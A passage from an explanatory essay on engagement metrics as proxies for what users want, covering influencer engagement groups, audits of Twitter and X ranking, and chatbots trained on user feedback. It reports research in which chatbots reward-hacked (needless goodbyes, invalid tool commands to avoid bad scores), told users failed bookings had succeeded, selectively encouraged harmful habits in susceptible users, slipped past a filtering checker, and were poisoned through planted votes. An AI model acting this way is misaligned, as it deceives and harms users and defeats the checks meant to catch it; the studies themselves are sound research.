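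Members hope to earn more from advertisers, who often pay influencers according to past engagement. During the study period, only 19% of firms that used influencers said they tracked the resulting sales. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission banned the sale and purchase of fake indicators of influence, such as followers or views. The rule does not directly cover members who trade engagement with each other, though Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar think it should.

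#### When trading does harm

They treat some such groups as more harmful than others. In their model, topics lie around a circle, and the angle between two influencers' topics measures how different the topics are. When one influencer engages with another's post, the platform shows the post to the followers of the influencer who engaged. Its value to each follower is the cosine of the angle, which is 1 for the same topic, 0 at 90° and −1 for opposite topics. The post also uses up some of each follower's attention, by an amount equal to the sine of the angle up to 90° and to 1 beyond that.

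An influencer who engages with someone else's post risks boring their own followers but receives only part of the benefit, because the other influencer gains too. Influencers therefore engage with each other less than would be best for everyone. For example, if the difference between topics is measured as an angle, an influencer who receives half the benefit will engage only with topics up to 27° away, where half the cosine equals the sine. The best limit for everyone is at least 45°. A group can bring its members closer to that limit by requiring them to engage with each other's posts in return.

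Advertising money can lead a group to set a higher limit than is best for everyone. Suppose each influencer has 10 followers, and a follower's attention to a perfectly matched post is worth as much to an advertiser as to the follower. The best limit for everyone is then 62°, but a group that considers only its members' interests chooses 85°. If advertising pays enough and advertisers cannot distinguish traded engagement from natural engagement, small groups drop the limit. Followers and advertisers then get no benefit on average, because the average cosine around the whole circle is zero, and followers still give up their attention.

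#### What the comments were worth

Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar examined nine real groups run by the same organiser. Six general groups accepted posts on any topic. The other three each specialised, in fitness and health, fashion and beauty, or travel and food. The groups' chat records from before August 2020 covered 220,893 Instagram posts by 21,068 users.

For 8,507 of these influencers, the researchers compared the influencer's interests with those of three kinds of user: group members who had to comment, an outsider who had commented by choice, and outsiders picked at random. In one version of the comparison, a language model converted the hashtags in each user's posts into lists of numbers, which the researchers used to calculate how similar two users' interests were. Another version used photos as well as text.

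In the general groups, the average similarity between an influencer and a voluntary commenter was 0.574. It was 0.058 lower for members who had to comment and 0.071 lower for random users. If a voluntary comment has its full value to an advertiser and a random user's comment has none, the value of a required comment is

1 − 0.058 / 0.071 = 18%

Across samples and measures, the range was 3–18% for the general groups and 60–85% for the specialised ones. An analysis of topics showed a similar pattern. Voluntary commenters posted about the influencer's main topic 42% of the time, compared with 22% for required commenters from general groups. Required commenters from specialised groups matched the influencer's topic about as well as voluntary ones did.

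These percentages measure a comment's value only by a match of interests. A member of a fitness group may well belong to the right audience for a fitness post, but has to comment on it whether it is good or bad, so the comment is no evidence of the post's quality. Members of specialised groups could mislead a ranking system more than members of general ones, because their comments look more like those of the post's real audience.

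The study does not show how much the groups increased anyone's reach. After joining, influencers got more likes and comments on their posts and were more likely to have disclosed sponsored posts. But influencers may join a group while also trying other ways to grow, so Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar make no causal claim beyond the engagement that the groups' rules required.

### Feeds that rank by prediction

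Together, these studies show that people can plant early signals cheaply, and that even one can affect how well an item does. They are a weaker guide to bought engagement in today's feeds, because the experiments that planted votes on live sites are more than ten years old, and Reddit then ranked posts by their votes. In a feed that ranks by prediction, a bought like may have much less effect, except where the system uses early likes directly, as in X's slot for new posts.

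Bought likes could work against the buyer if the feed's model learns from them. The NATO centre found that accounts selling engagement mostly promoted things like cryptocurrency scams and commercial offers, so the model might show the post to people interested in those things, who would scroll past it.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) provides recent evidence on how such feeds learn. It examines a short-video platform's campaign to reduce unhealthy late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities encouraged people to rest, for a randomly chosen group of users. In the week of the campaign, these users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%. Their use remained higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

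The researchers think the feed had underestimated how much some users liked videos with celebrities. Because it seldom showed them such videos, it got few responses that could correct that estimate. The campaign gave it new responses to learn from, and it kept recommending related videos after the boost stopped.

A brief push can therefore have lasting effects on a feed that learns from behaviour. But here the push came from the platform itself, which then recorded the responses of real viewers. Someone who buys likes starts with fake responses and gains real viewers only if the feed acts on those responses. Measuring how often that happens would require buying engagement for randomly chosen posts and comparing how many real people saw them with how many saw similar posts without it. Platforms can count those people much more easily than outsiders can.

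## Audits that compare engagement with what users say they want

Outsiders have little access to a platform's records, but users can share their own feeds. In these audits, researchers collect the posts a platform has ranked for a real user and build a second feed for the same person without the ranking, usually from accounts the user follows. They then ask the user about both sets of posts, or about what the user cares about in general. The second feed lets researchers tell whether a user sees angry posts because of the ranking or because the user follows accounts that post them.

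### Twitter's ranking in February 2023

Smitha Milli and five colleagues audited Twitter from 11 to 27 February 2023 and published the results in 2025 in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They recruited 806 American adults through an online work platform. All said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Some took part more than once, so the researchers collected 1,730 pairs of feeds.

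Each participant installed a Chrome extension that copied the first ten tweets in their ranked feed and covered the page while copying them. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the participant followed. On average, two or three tweets appeared in both feeds. Participants then answered questions about every tweet, in random order. They judged the author's emotions and reported their own. If a tweet was political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it attacked the other side and how it made them feel about the left and the right. For every tweet, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

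The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations of the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Anger felt by readers, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
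| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see similar tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see similar tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

In the paper's preprint, 62% of the political tweets in the ranked feed expressed anger and 46% attacked the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Much of the anger therefore came from the accounts people followed, and the ranking added to it. The researchers got similar results when GPT-4, rather than the readers, judged the tweets.

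Tweets from the other side made up 16% of political tweets in the ranked feed and 11% in the chronological one, so the ranking did not shut out opposing views. The researchers had expected the ranked feed to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, but it slightly raised happiness along with anger, sadness and anxiety.

The last two rows bear most directly on engagement as a proxy. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. But participants rated its tweets only slightly higher overall than tweets chosen only for being recent, and they rated its political tweets lower. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what these users said they wanted, especially for politics.

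### Re-ranking by users' answers

The researchers also used the answers to build a third feed for each person. They gave a tweet 1 point if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed was happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's.

This feed also favored the reader's own side. Almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by political opponents. Almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and Twitter's.

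Agan and colleagues found that, on Facebook, ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. Milli's team found the opposite for political groups, and suggests that people may favour their own political side deliberately as well as on impulse.

A small change in how the researchers broke ties removed most of the side effect. Readers could choose from only three answers, so many tweets had the same score, and the researchers had originally ordered these at random. When they broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed satisfied stated preferences equally well, contained far less hostility and did not increase exposure to the reader's own side.

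Nobody used either of these feeds, and the researchers had few tweets to choose from. Each person had rated about 18 different tweets, so the new feed kept more than half. A platform choosing from a thousand posts might find polite ones from political opponents that users would welcome.

Rating tweets one at a time may also miss part of what people want. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* considered the balance and variety of views in a feed as a whole. Someone could answer "no" to each of five tweets by opponents and still object to a feed that left out such tweets entirely.

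### X's ranking and users' values

Epstein and colleagues audited X in September and October 2024 with 715 active American users. They asked users about their values and compared these with the values expressed in their feeds, rather than asking whether users wanted particular posts. They used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes caring, tradition, achievement and independent thought.

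They scored posts for these values with a method from *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), for which 1,079 people had rated 5,211 posts. The raters often disagreed. For example, everyone saw concern for others in a post saying that not all disabilities are visible, but only some saw humility. The average rank correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was 0.201. Off-the-shelf GPT-4o agreed with people less, at 0.165. Training it on posts that people had agreed about raised the correlation to 0.294, and adjusting its scores to each person with 25 calibration questions raised it to 0.334.

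These figures understate agreement because most posts express few values and the measure penalises small differences heavily. Even so, the scores for any one post are rough, so the audit can only be informative about averages over many posts.

The team then looked at all the recent posts from accounts each user followed and estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in the For You feed. X amplified posts about tradition, following rules and the security of society, and demoted posts about caring, dependability and concern for all people.

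Finally, the researchers ranked each user's 19 values by importance and compared that ranking with several others. For example, if a user ranks five values in the order caring, tolerance, independence, security, tradition, and a feed promotes them in the order independence, tradition, tolerance, caring, security, the correlation between the two rankings is −0.2.

| Compared with the user's own values | All users | Democrats | Republicans |
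|---|---|---|---|
| Values in posts from followed accounts | 0.302 | – | – |
| Values X amplified | −0.150 | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values X amplified, repeat study | – | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Values users thought X amplified | – | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Values in posts users liked | – | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts users reposted | – | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts users replied to | – | −0.070 | 0.056 |

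People followed accounts that broadly matched their values, with no difference between the parties. From those accounts' posts, X tended to pick ones that fitted Democrats' values less well. The correlation for Republicans was close to zero in both studies and had opposite signs, so the evidence of misalignment is much stronger for Democrats.

The paper appears to compare every user with the same list of amplified values. If so, the correlation of −0.229 for Democrats means that their priorities differ from what X promotes in general, not that X had learned to show each Democrat the wrong posts. A user who cares most about the values X demotes would get a negative correlation even if X ignored that user's behavior.

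### Replies as a sign of disagreement

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop between replies and the feed explains the mismatch. Their explanation has four steps, with different evidence for each.

1. Users reply to posts that fit their values less well than the posts they like. The team observed this, but with little data. They could analyse 961 reactions, from 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, the result rests on about 65 replies.
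2. These replies express disagreement. The team inferred this, because they scored the posts and not the replies. A mismatch of values need not be a quarrel. Someone who cares little about achievement may still congratulate a friend on a promotion.
3. X gives predicted replies a large weight. Published code supports this for 2023 and 2026, but neither release dates from autumn 2024.
4. The model learns from the replies and shows the user more posts of the same kind. This is also an inference. The team recorded reactions during the 24 hours after it had collected the feeds, so these particular replies cannot have shaped those feeds. They can only indicate what the users had done before.

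The best support for the fourth step is still Nikita Bier's statement about angry replies. According to 404 Media, Bier also wrote that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude after X heavily boosted the reply predictor for friends' posts in July 2026, but he gave no data.

Other research partly supports the second step. Daniel Mochon and Janet Schwartz call the tendency to engage more with opposing views the "confrontation effect". The journal OBHDP (2024) summarises their six studies in *New article in OBHDP (October 23rd, 2024)*. Posts that contradicted people's beliefs provoked outrage, which made people engage more, especially when the topic mattered to them or the post seemed threatening. The evidence came from Twitter, Facebook and online experiments, according to Tulane University's *Rage clicks*.

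But *Cross-Partisan Interactions on Twitter* (Çetinkaya, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) examined a random sample of tweets from 2020 and found that only about a third of replies crossed party lines. The share was nearly the same for both parties. It would therefore be a mistake to read every reply as disagreement, or every reply as interest.

Data from the 2024 election count against the explanation for the gap between the parties. Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026), in *F*** You Biden*, analysed 2.4 million direct replies to political posts on X from May to November 2024. Both parties' accounts sent somewhat more toxic replies to the other party than to their own. Republican accounts sent 756,671 replies to Democratic posts, while Democratic accounts sent 205,607 to Republican ones. Among replies where both the author and the post had a clear party, 65% of those from Republican accounts crossed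 party lines, compared with 44% of those from Democratic accounts.

Epstein and colleagues found that Republicans' feeds fitted their values better than Democrats' feeds did. If arguing with the other side were enough to make a feed fit worse, Republicans' feeds should have fitted worse. The comparison is imperfect because Singh and colleagues collected posts by political keywords and used a language model to guess each author's party, which is not the same as the author's values. Another explanation seems at least as plausible. The posts that got the most engagement across X fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats', so a ranking that promotes widely popular posts could produce the gap regardless of whom individual users reply to. Epstein told 404 Media that the gap might come from a larger supply of right-wing posts or from differences in how people react, and declined to speculate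 further.

### What a mismatch can prove

A gap between engagement and survey answers shows that engagement is a poor proxy only if the answers are a good guide to what users want. Careless answers mostly add noise, which shrinks the measured differences between feeds. Participants in the Twitter audit answered questions for about half an hour, and some probably got tired, but the researchers excluded anyone who failed their attention checks. Fatigue is therefore unlikely to explain why participants rated the ranked political tweets lower.

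Idealised answers are more of a problem because they can create a gap where none exists. People may say they want calm, balanced posts because that seems the right answer. This matters more for the X audit, since general values are a poor guide to what people want in a feed. Someone who cares about nature may go to X for football. Idealised answers are less likely in the Twitter audit, which asked about tweets like the one on the screen.

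The result also depends on how researchers turn values into a ranking. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users chose the values they wanted a feed to promote. The order of posts in the resulting feeds had no correlation with the engagement ranking. Engagement is still a poor guide to those values, but a better one than the negative figures for Democrats on X suggest.

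Both audits relied on volunteers willing to let researchers read their feeds. In the Twitter audit, the volunteers were younger than Twitter users in a national election survey and more likely to be Democrats (56% compared with 43%). The X audit recruited people willing to install a browser extension and matched them to quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, although Stanford HAI describes them as randomly selected. Quotas cannot correct for other differences between such volunteers and other users, such as more interest in how feeds work.

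Neither audit is evidence of gaming, because an honest post that happens to annoy people would produce the same mismatch as one written to annoy them. Comparing two feeds at one moment could even hide gaming. If users have learned to write angrier posts because the ranking rewards anger, those posts also appear in the chronological feed, and the comparison cancels them out. Milli's team notes that the ranking's long-term effect on anger and hostility could therefore be larger than they measured.

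### The case for trusting behaviour

Economists have traditionally trusted what people choose, known as their revealed preferences, more than what they say. People can state a preference without acting on it, survey answers often fail to predict behaviour, and participants may say what they think researchers want to hear. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that moving users from a chronological to an algorithmic feed raised their engagement in a seven-week experiment on X in 2023.

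An angry reply can also reflect a real preference. Someone may want to know what opponents are tweeting, or feel a duty to correct them, and still answer "no" when asked whether they want more tweets like those. A feed built from the survey answers would take away their chance to read and correct those opponents.

The argument is weaker when people act on impulse. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host whose guest has eaten a whole bowl of crisps. The host could take this as a request for more, but the guest may be hoping someone will move the bowl. If the guest had finished the salad, a refill would be a safer guess.

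In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a considered self. After each item, the impulsive self carries on automatically with probability p. The considered self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each one it still wants more with probability q. W is what the time spent on an item would have been worth elsewhere. On average,

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

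benefit to the considered self = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items the considered self wanted, and the second covers those the user kept viewing afterwards on impulse. If the expected benefit is negative, the considered self avoids the platform altogether.

The table uses invented values of v = 1.4 and W = 1.

| Content | p | q | Items viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
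| Starting point | 0 | 4/5 | 5 | 2 |
| Harder to stop | 1/2 | 4/5 | 6 | 1 |
| Harder still to stop | 2/3 | 4/5 | 7 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 5/6 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Interesting for even longer | 0 | 6/7 | 7 | 2.8 |

A platform that measures only the length of visits can't distinguish the second row from the fourth, or the third from the fifth, even though in each pair it makes users worse off in one row and better off in the other. If it makes the content any harder to stop using than in the third row, the user quits, and visit length, which had risen steadily, drops to zero.

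Content that is hard to stop may also be more enjoyable, so it is not always bad for users. Suppose that v rises by 0.08 for every 0.1 increase in p. The benefit then climbs from 2 to 3 as visits lengthen from five items to six, and falls to zero by the time they reach about ten. OpenAI's researchers found the same rise and fall when they optimised against reward models, but here the cause is a conflict within the user. Engagement is therefore a fair guide to welfare until visits reach about six items, but is misleading beyond that.

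In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, even a platform that wants only to make users happy goes wrong by treating behaviour as preference. But Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that what users want on reflection is what counts, which a defender of revealed preference would dispute.

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted to read with ones based on what they ideally wanted to read. People were more likely to choose the first kind, and enjoyed them more. After the second kind, they felt that their time had been better spent and that they were better off, and they were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. A platform that judged the two by clicks would pick the first, while one that measured return visits might pick the second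 if people returned as they said they would.

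## Experiments that train chatbots on user signals

Companies can train a chatbot on the same kinds of signals that social media feeds use, such as reactions and repeat visits. The reward model then predicts users' behaviour instead of raters' choices. A few companies have published results from real users, and academic researchers have tried riskier versions of this training on simulated users.

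### Hearts at Meta

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a message to react with a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained the chatbot to earn more hearts. They wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. To check the last criterion, they looked at which users were still using the chatbot 8 to 14 days after their first day. Users whose first-day share of messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

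The training and testing had five steps:

1. The team collected one million examples. Each contained a response, up to ten turns of conversation before it, and whether the user gave a heart. Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, so the team added extra examples with hearts until they made up 10% of the set.
2. They trained a reward model, built on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to estimate the probability of a heart.
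3. They tested it on ten versions of the chatbot that nobody had trained to earn hearts. For each version, they averaged the predicted probability over responses to the same 10,000 prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in heart rates in live tests.
4. They trained three new versions of a larger model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, each scored by a reward model that had learned from expert raters. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.
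5. They randomly assigned users to the three versions and counted hearts over at least a million prompts for each.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts in the live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average predicted probability of a heart | 2.21% | 2.60% | 2.93% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

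In a million messages, the increases would mean roughly 1,097 and 1,280 hearts instead of 1,000. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. That interval is probably too narrow because it treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send many.

The team reports the drops in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These scores came from the helpfulness reward model, not from users in the live test, and percentages of them mean little because such scores have no natural zero. Differences are easier to interpret. In the standard formula for these models, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

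1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the team kept the scores on their original scale, the 0.25 gap between the first and last versions means an expert would prefer the first version's answer about 56% of the time. The loss is real, but smaller than "16%" makes it sound.

The goodbyes arose because users tend to give hearts when they are ending a conversation. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average one to have a heart. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the first version. The version with the highest weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When one user repeatedly typed gibberish, it answered each message with another goodbye.

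The word "bye" can explain only a small part of the 28% increase in hearts. If a goodbye doubles the chance of a heart, raising the share of goodbyes from 0.72% to 2.8% adds about 2% to the total. Most of the rest probably came from tone. Responses became more cheerful and gained exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. A warmer tone may be what people want in those conversations, so it would be wrong to call the whole increase gaming.

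But training on hearts could not make the chatbot more accurate. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual responses from non-factual ones and sometimes penalised the chatbot for justified refusals. They considered the reward model useful only for tone and style.

They also give no retention figures from the live test, although retention was a reason for choosing hearts. Any effect on retention would have been hard to detect, because the link they found was for a difference of ten percentage points in hearts, and training raised hearts by 0.028 points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, that increase would improve the odds of staying by only about 0.02%. Hearts may not cause people to stay at all, since people who like the chatbot are likely both to give hearts and to come back.

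### Continued conversation at Chai

Two years earlier, the makers of Chai had rewarded almost the opposite behaviour. Chai is an app in which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which the company used a small reward model to choose the best of four possible responses each time, without retraining the chatbot itself.

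The reward model learned from records of what users did after each response. One version predicted whether the conversation would continue. Another predicted whether the user would leave the response alone instead of pressing "retry" for a different one. A third predicted whether both would happen. For 30 days, the company compared each version with the plain chatbot on separate groups of new users.

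| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retries | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| No retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users were normally active on day 30, the best version would have kept 13%. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the second and third versions may not really differ.

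The version that lengthened conversations most did the least to improve retention, so conversation length was a doubtful guide even to the company's own commercial goal. One possible reason is that people also send another message to correct the chatbot or repeat a question, whereas a retry is a complaint about one particular response. Length also depends on things other than what the chatbot writes. When the researchers delayed responses by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter.

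Irvine and colleagues measured little besides engagement. They did not examine whether the conversations left people happier or lonelier, whether anyone came to depend on the app, or whether users thought their time was well spent. They also didn't describe how the selected responses differed from the rejected ones, so nobody would have noticed a pattern like Meta's goodbyes.

Retention is still better evidence of value than the length of a visit. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, people may prolong a visit on impulse, but they decide on reflection whether to use a platform at all. If that were true of Chai, a 30% gain in retention would suggest a real benefit. That assumption is generous for a companionship app, because returning can also become a habit.

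The same message can count as a success under one company's signal and a failure under the other's. A kind "good night" to a user who is going to bed may well earn a heart, but under Chai's first label, the chatbot's last message in a conversation always counts as a failure, however good it is.

### Other signals from live users

Meta has since tried several signals in another product, the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind them. The team trained separate models to predict various user signals, including a thumbs-up and whether the user would send another message within ten minutes. These two largely agreed with raters' preferences about which version was better. Even so, the team decided that they were unsuitable as direct rewards, for four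 reasons:

- Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. The team compares this to the sycophancy OpenAI had found in ChatGPT.
- Users tend not to react to an early clarifying question but do react to the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions depends on the activity. A predictor can therefore do well by recognising a romantic role-play, without judging the response.
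- The predictor gives too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed earlier in the conversation.

The main reward came from paid raters, who chose the more engaging of two responses. The predicted signals only helped select training examples. Using raters avoided some of the noise in user reactions, but the target was still engagement, and the paper does not measure whether the characters were good for their users.

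Cursor, which makes programming software, trains its coding assistant more directly on users' responses. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they turn these responses into rewards and release a new version as often as every five hours. In a live test, the share of the assistant's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

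Training distorted the assistant's behavior in two ways. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the assistant sent an invalid command to one of its tools, so an invalid command on a hard task protected the assistant from a bad score. Training made such commands more common, and Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures. The assistant also began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the assistant was editing less often and changed the reward.

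Training can thus make a chatbot ask more or fewer questions, depending on the signal. Training on hearts halved the number of follow-up questions at Meta, while Cursor's reward produced needless ones. Training with an ordinary reward model, based on raters' preferences, can also increase engagement bait, as it did for versions of Llama 3.1 in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025).

| Signal | Where | What improved | Distortion |
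|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | Meta AI | Hearts, by up to 28% | Needless goodbyes, half as many follow-up questions, lower helpfulness scores |
| Conversation continues | Chai | Retention, by 12.1% | Not studied, but the label counts every farewell as a failure |
| No retry | Chai | Retention, by 24.7% | Not studied, but a user who gives up without pressing "retry" counts as satisfied |
| Thumbs-up | Meta's AI characters | Not used as a direct reward | The predictor favours flattery and long answers |
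| Responses to code edits | Cursor | Edits kept, by 2.28% | Invalid commands, needless clarifying questions |

Combining Chai's two labels may have worked well because they have different gaps. A user who leaves in annoyance without pressing "retry" counts as satisfied under the second label but not under the first.

Jackson and colleagues see an advantage in training on real people. In a simulation, a model that exploits a flaw just gets a higher score, but real users trying to finish a job will notice and complain, so each exploit serves as a bug report. This is a fair point about programming, where broken code soon causes trouble. It applies less well when users can't see the failure, or when they enjoy it.

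### Simulated users who can be misled

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training teaches a chatbot to mislead its users. The researchers simulated the users because testing this on real people would be unethical. One language model played the users and rated the chatbot's responses, and the researchers repeatedly trained the chatbot, a small version of Llama 3, on its best-rated and worst-rated conversations.

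The researchers chose four situations in which they expected trouble. In one, the chatbot tried to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, and the booking system failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned it. After training, the chatbot often told users that the booking had succeeded. At other times it tried to talk them out of the trip, or asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong. In the other three situations, it learned to encourage harmful habits that users wanted to keep, to play down the risks when users were undecided, and to agree with users' political opinions, however extreme.

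#### Treating susceptible users differently

Real users would not all reward bad advice, so in the conversations about harmful habits, the researchers made only some users susceptible. These users gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged the habit. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, it learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the others appropriate advice. This also happened when the profiles did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

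An invented example shows why such a small group matters. Suppose encouragement raises a susceptible user's rating by 1 point and lowers anyone else's by 1 point. If 2% of users are susceptible, encouraging everyone changes the average rating by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96. Encouraging only the susceptible users changes it by +0.02. The gain is tiny, but no lower ratings offset it, because the users who would give them never receive the encouragement.

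Average scores can hide the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

#### Safeguards

The researchers tried two safeguards. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little in the conversations about harmful habits, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have wrongly believed that the safeguard had worked.

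Second, they had another language model check the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four variants they tried was clearly best. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and more often steered users away from booking, which was harder for the checker to detect. In the conversations about harmful habits and politics, the checker caught most of the bad examples, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that got through.

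Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up were unrealistic, especially the scenario where undecided users had a good experience after taking a harmful risk and then rated the chatbot more highly. They also had no estimate of how many real users are susceptible. Their experiments are good evidence that a chatbot will learn to exploit susceptible users if those users' ratings enter the reward, but not of how often this happens in commercial chatbots.

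#### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, which they had instructed to stay truthful. They showed two versions of a sales pitch, campaign message or social media post to an audience of 20 simulated people, then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred.

The result that drew the most attention is a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media for a 7.5% gain in engagement. This result is for Qwen, whose share of posts with disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, and whose posts won 57.5% of comparisons with those of the untrained model. Llama's posts also became more popular, winning 52.4% of comparisons, but the share with disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Harmful content increased on the other four measures for both models, often by small amounts. For example, the share of Llama's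 sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%.

Real people responded much as the simulated audience did, at least to sales pitches. They chose the trained Llama model's pitch over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

### Planted feedback

Users can also give misleading ratings on purpose. In the Reddit experiments, planted votes affected how many people saw a single post. If a developer trains a chatbot on users' votes, planted votes can change what it tells everyone.

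Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed that a single user with no special access can do this just by writing prompts and voting on the responses. They tested it on small open models, using simulated records in which planted votes made up 10% of 2,000 training examples. In one test, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal on up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% before. The model's general abilities hardly changed, so an ordinary test of quality would not have detected the attack.

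The number of planted votes mattered more than their share. In a test with false financial news, 100 planted votes among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate of false answers from 34% to 73%. Hillel and colleagues suggest that honest feedback doesn't dilute a few dishonest votes, though developers often assume it will. Their explanation is that the planted votes all push in one direction, and the honest ones don't counteract them because they concern other subjects.

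The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. It then made false claims about the invented animal and the news only when very many votes were planted. In a preliminary test with half of 10,000 votes planted, the model repeated the false content in 16% of its answers. Making it write insecure code was easier, perhaps because it could already write such code. The researchers trained only small open models on planted votes, and companies that run commercial chatbots may filter suspicious votes before training.

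### Why accurate predictions do not prevent exploitation

Across ten versions of a chatbot, the predictions of Meta's reward model had a correlation of 0.95 with how often users reacted with a heart. Because ten is a small sample, the 95% interval for the correlation is wide, from about 0.80 to 0.99. Even a perfect correlation would not have ruled out the chatbot's goodbyes.

In conversations with those ten versions, the chatbot would mostly have said goodbye when the user was leaving. Scoring goodbyes highly caused few errors there, because people who say a friendly goodbye are often satisfied. The data contained little about what happens when a chatbot says goodbye to someone who has just said hello, but training then produced such responses because they scored well. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is a causal failure. The end of a pleasant conversation leads to both the goodbye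 and the heart, but an extra goodbye does not make a conversation pleasant.

An error can be too rare to affect a test and still take over in training. Suppose that one response in 1,000 is a misplaced goodbye and that the reward model wrongly scores it above everything else. If these are its only errors, it is right 99.9% of the time. Now suppose that the chatbot writes four responses to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and training makes the chatbot's responses match the ones picked. If p is the share of misplaced goodbyes before a round, the share afterwards is

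1 − (1 − p)⁴

The share rises from 0.1% to 0.4%, then to 1.6%, 6.2%, 23%, 64% and 98% after the sixth round. Meta also picked the best of four responses, but it limited how far the model could move from its starting point and gave more weight to helpfulness. The share of responses with "bye" reached only 2.8%.

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, researchers added a bonus to the reward whenever a response contained the word "absolutely". Over 100 training steps, models learned to exploit the bonus almost fully.

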